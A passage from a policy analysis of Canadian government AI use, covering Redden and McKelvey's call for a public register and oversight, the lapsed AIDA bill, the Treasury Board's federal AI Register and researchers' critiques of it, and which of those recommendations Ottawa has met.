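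The detailed case studies are therefore stronger evidence than the totals. Michigan's case shows that averaging income can produce false accusations, no matter how many other fraud systems work well. But a failure rate can't be calculated from the 61 cases, because nobody knew how many systems these governments were running. Dividing Canada's eight cases by the TAG register's total wouldn't produce one either, because most of the eight were local or provincial and the register is almost entirely federal.

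There could also be more failures than cancellations, since MiDAS and robodebt both ran for years after people pointed out their errors. To measure a failure rate, researchers would have to list every system in use on a given date and follow each one until it ended.

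## Redden's recommendations and what Ottawa has done

Redden wants governments to keep such a list themselves. In April 2024, while Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), she and McKelvey called in The Conversation for a permanent public register, fuller disclosure, better-funded oversight, meaningful public consultation and a law that covers government. Ottawa has since published a register, but it has done much less about oversight of the systems and recourse for people when a system makes an error in their case.

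### The recommendations and the reasons for them

Redden and McKelvey want an independent public authority with enough resources to maintain the register. They argue that policy makers and the public need to see how agencies and businesses already use AI before they can develop effective oversight. Amsterdam, Helsinki, New York and Nantes already had registers. Redden told the Canadian Press, in a story carried by CTV News, that outsiders can't easily do this work, and her own team's list lacked many basic facts. She and McKelvey say less about why the authority should be independent, but a department has an obvious interest in making its own systems look good.

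They also want agencies to explain what each system is for, disclose more about how they bought it and how the supplier works, and answer citizens' requests for information. They note that other advocates would add audit results and details of the datasets and variables. Such details can matter more than a general description. An entry saying that Michigan's unemployment software compared claimants' reports with employers' records would have sounded harmless, but a careful reader would have seen the flaw if the entry had said that the software spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks.

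Their complaint about oversight was partly about funding. That month the prime minister had announced $2.4 billion to increase the use of AI, and they said only 4 percent of it, about $96 million, was for AI's social impacts. That share included help for workers who might lose their jobs and what they called a "paltry" amount for a planned AI and data commissioner. They did not say how much the commissioner should get, but they pointed to research on the strain that individuals, communities and review bodies face when trying to stop a harmful system already in use.

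Redden and McKelvey want the public to discuss whether governments should use AI for a given task at all, as well as where and how. They called past consultations "largely theatrical" because adoption continued despite public concern, especially about facial recognition.

They based this criticism on a report about Canada that their team released the same day. The report was part of Shaping AI, a project with research teams in Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Canadian team studied a decade of AI governance and found little critical discussion of AI's risks at any level of government, and a failure to consult the public. Policy makers had treated AI mainly as a matter of economic and industrial policy, and federal procurement policies had largely sidelined its social effects. Redden and McKelvey blame this record for Canadians' unusually low trust in AI. That is plausible,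 but they don't show that the policies caused the distrust.

### Why they opposed AIDA

AIDA, the last part of Bill C-27, was the first federal bill aimed specifically at AI. It would have created new duties for "high-impact" systems, such as software used in employment, but most government uses would have been exempt. A company that used AI to screen job applicants might therefore have had legal duties that the Department of National Defence, which had also tried this, would not. The Canadian Labour Congress and two public-sector unions wanted the bill to cover departments, agencies and Crown corporations (companies owned by the government). Redden and McKelvey contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act and a White House executive order, both of which applied to government institutions at the time.

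Redden told the Canadian Press that the number of tools in her register showed how serious the omission was. Visa triage and the flagging of bankrupt debtors support her argument better than the total, which includes many tools that a law aimed at high-impact systems would probably have ignored. The government already had the Directive for its own decisions, but this is an internal policy that the Treasury Board can change without a vote in Parliament. A law could have given an outside body the power to enforce the rules.

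Redden and McKelvey also said the government had rushed AIDA without meaningful consultation. In their view, the act failed to address Indigenous rights and data sovereignty (Indigenous peoples' control over data about them) and lacked input from the creative and cultural sectors. They wanted Parliament to separate AIDA from the rest of Bill C-27 and send it back for consultation and redrafting. Parliament did not do so, and the whole bill, including the plan for a commissioner under AIDA, lapsed when the session ended in January 2025.

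### The first federal AI Register

In 2025 the government's first AI strategy for the public service made a public register a priority. That September officials still had no complete list of federal AI projects and no launch date for the register, according to Global News' *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects*. The Treasury Board Secretariat published the first version of the register on November 28.

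The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat manages the register, so the register is not independent in Redden's sense. The Secretariat also promotes AI adoption across government. It says the register's first version used existing government data that departments had validated. Its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records that officials chose the fields after looking at good practice elsewhere and at what data they already had.

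In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, describes the register as a rough dataset meant to start a discussion. She counts 23 data categories, including English and French versions of the same information. Each entry gives the system's name, purpose, responsible department, main users and developer or vendor, and whether the system is in development, in production or retired. It also describes the system's capabilities, data sources and expected results, and shows whether it uses personal information and whether users are notified. Including each system's status is a clear improvement on the TAG register, whose sources often didn't show whether a system was still in use.

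The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers and virtual assistants. Kara Beckles of the Treasury Board had told the Canadian Press that officials didn't want to record every email an analyst wrote with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

Scassa points to more serious gaps. She suggests linking each entry to any published impact assessment and stating whether a human oversees the system, and at what stage. The Dutch national register lists the specific data points a system relies on, while the Canadian one gives only general sources. Scassa also wants to know how systems perform, including whether they reduce backlogs, save money or generate complaints. She accepts that some cybersecurity and national security tools may need to stay secret, but she thinks the use of facial recognition and predictive policing should be disclosed, and the Dutch register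 lists both.

Redden and McKelvey had asked for registers of AI and automated decision systems, but the federal register covers only AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* notes that the immigration department's Chinook tool does not appear on it by name. Since the department says Chinook contains no AI, the register's rules may exclude it. Those rules are a weakness, because they might also have excluded the income-averaging systems in Michigan and Australia.

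### What researchers found in the 409 entries

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Dipto Das and three colleagues at the University of Toronto analysed the complete register, which listed 409 systems from 42 institutions. They counted features of the systems, then coded the written descriptions using ADMAPS, a framework for studying how algorithms, bureaucratic procedures and staff discretion interact in public services. Das did the first round of coding, and the four researchers settled disagreements through discussion. They also recorded what the descriptions left out.

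| Feature | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Designed for government employees | 86.3% |
| In development | 44% |
| Built in house | 43.3% |
| In production | 39% |
| Built by outside vendors | 38.1% |
| No data source given | 24.4% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |

A system for employees can still affect the public. Border officers use one called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the list. Das and his colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review the flags, so it is unclear whether an officer can treat a flag as one clue among many or has to screen the traveller.

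Entries generally covered what the software could do and how it would save time, but rarely covered how staff learn to use it, how much discretion staff keep, or how the software might fail. Departments were more open about uncertainty in pilot projects, which they described using words such as "testing" or "exploring". They presented many working systems as reliable, including one that checks identity documents for Social Insurance Numbers, even though poor images and new kinds of fraud can cause errors.

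The researchers also noticed few completed impact assessments. They did not work out how many of the systems needed one, so the small number, like the TAG register's total, is not a compliance rate. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear on the register, which doesn't show whether the others have no AI or have not reported it.

Das and his colleagues studied the register, not the systems. They acknowledge that they could not see undocumented tools, informal workarounds or staff's daily practices, and that a different framework might have highlighted other things. They also did not calculate how consistently different coders would label the same entry. Their evidence that information is missing is stronger than their interpretation of why, since a department may train its staff well and not mention it on a form that has no question about training.

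### The government's case for its approach

Ottawa argues for AI mainly on the grounds of efficiency. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* reports that the immigration department's models have sped up more than 7 million routine cases, leaving staff more time for complex ones. Another program screens air cargo for explosives and other threats before takeoff, and with AI its coverage rose from 6 percent of flights to all of them. These figures measure speed and coverage, not accuracy, but they show why officials see a downside to moving slowly.

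The register is also meant to prevent duplication. Beckles told the Canadian Press that the government didn't want five departments building the same kind of tool at once. It had already worked with the federal Translation Bureau on a translation system for low-risk documents, which it planned to extend across departments. This purpose may explain some of the register's design, since managers looking for software to reuse need to know who made it and what it does, but not how to challenge a decision, as someone refused a visa would.

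Finally, officials argue that the rules should depend on how risky a system is. Requiring an impact assessment for a spell checker would take up staff time without protecting anyone. But this approach works only if departments rate the risk of their own systems correctly.

In *Mark Carney Thinks AI Will Save Money. It Will Also Cost Lives* (2026), Natasha Tusikov, a criminologist at York University, and Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, object to using AI to cut costs. The government planned to eliminate 28,000 jobs by 2029. Tusikov and Haggart argue that human review works only if staff have the time, skill and authority to question the software. People tend to trust a computer's output, especially when they are rushed, and may lose the expertise to catch its mistakes. Stephen Burt, the government's chief data officer, was also cautious about savings, telling the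 Canadian Press in 2025 that officials were still working out what AI would deliver.

### Whether a register makes government accountable

Das and his colleagues warn that the register may offer "visibility without contestability". People can learn that a system exists but not how it affected their case or how to challenge the result.

Tusikov and Haggart describe a case in which the immigration department acknowledged using generative AI in rejecting an application for permanent residence. The software had produced a false account of the applicant's current job duties, and the department refused her because those duties didn't match the Canadian experience she claimed. She could have learned from a register entry that the department used such a tool, but to correct the mistake she needed to see the false text and reach someone who could reopen her file.

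Hannah Louise Smith, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, explains in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* (2025) why more disclosure may not be enough. Several agencies and suppliers may share responsibility for a system, and companies can use trade secrecy to hide parts of it. An explanation of one refused benefit may not reveal a bias that affects thousands of applicants. Many people also don't know their rights. Smith therefore wants citizen involvement when governments introduce these systems and public monitoring afterwards.

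Redden would probably agree with much of this. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the federal register, but in 2024 she and McKelvey called their own register "a start" and presented public lists as a basis for debate and oversight. The cancelled systems suggest that people need both disclosure and a way to object. The Dutch system SyRI could list people as fraud risks without their knowledge, so they needed disclosure before they could object. In Michigan, people knew the state had accused them but often couldn't reach the agency, a problem that a public register would not have solved.

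### Where each recommendation stands

**Ottawa has partly met Redden's recommendation for an independent public register.** The register exists, and in June 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reported that a second version was on schedule for the end of the year. But it covers only the federal government's AI, and the government runs it. This may not change under Digital Transformation Canada, a new federal organization. The announcement quoted in Governance Matters' *Implementing AI in Government* (2026) states that the organization will take over some of the Secretariat's functions, but does not specify whether the register is among them. Open Government Partnership's *Publish a Government of Canada Artificial Intelligence (AI) Register* lists an independent review as pending, but the review would assess how well Ottawa kept its promise to publish a register, not the AI systems.

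Ottawa has partly met the recommendation to **disclose information about each system**. The first version gives purposes, vendors and general data sources. Ottawa has committed to adding how it trained each model, how it measures success, and what it does about quality, bias, privacy and accountability. That would meet much of the recommendation, although Ottawa has not specifically committed to publishing audit results or procurement terms.

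Redden's call for better-resourced regulators remains largely unmet. The planned AI and data commissioner never got a legal basis, and the 2025 revision of the Directive left enforcement inside government. The federal Privacy Commissioner can still investigate how departments handle personal information, as with the RCMP's use of Clearview AI, but the handling of personal information is only part of the problem. Funding has gone mainly to adopting AI. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, reports that the November 2026 budget included $1 billion for AI in departments and services, while the government was on pace to shrink the public service by 10 percent by 2029.

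**Ottawa has consulted the public more, but it has not met the recommendation to consult people on whether to use a system.** In October 2025 the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), consulted on a national AI strategy. More than 11,000 people took part, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* describes an open letter that criticized the short timeline and the number of industry members on the task force. The letter's supporters set up a competing consultation. From January to March 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used an online form to ask the public how to improve the register's content and features. Neither federal consultation gave people a say on whether a particular department should use a particular system.

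**Ottawa has not passed the law Redden recommended to cover government use of automated systems.** The Directive remains the main set of rules for federal automated decisions. The national strategy, *AI for All*, came out on June 4, 2026, and makes protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy a central pillar, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. It does not replace AIDA, because a strategy creates no legal duties. From July to September, the government consulted on five transparency issues, listed in ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026). None is specific to government decisions, but two of them, telling people when they are interacting with AI and tracking serious incidents, could help people who deal with departments if Ottawa applies them to itself. A public record of incidents would be especially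 useful to researchers like Redden, who have had to find evidence of harm in court cases and news reports.
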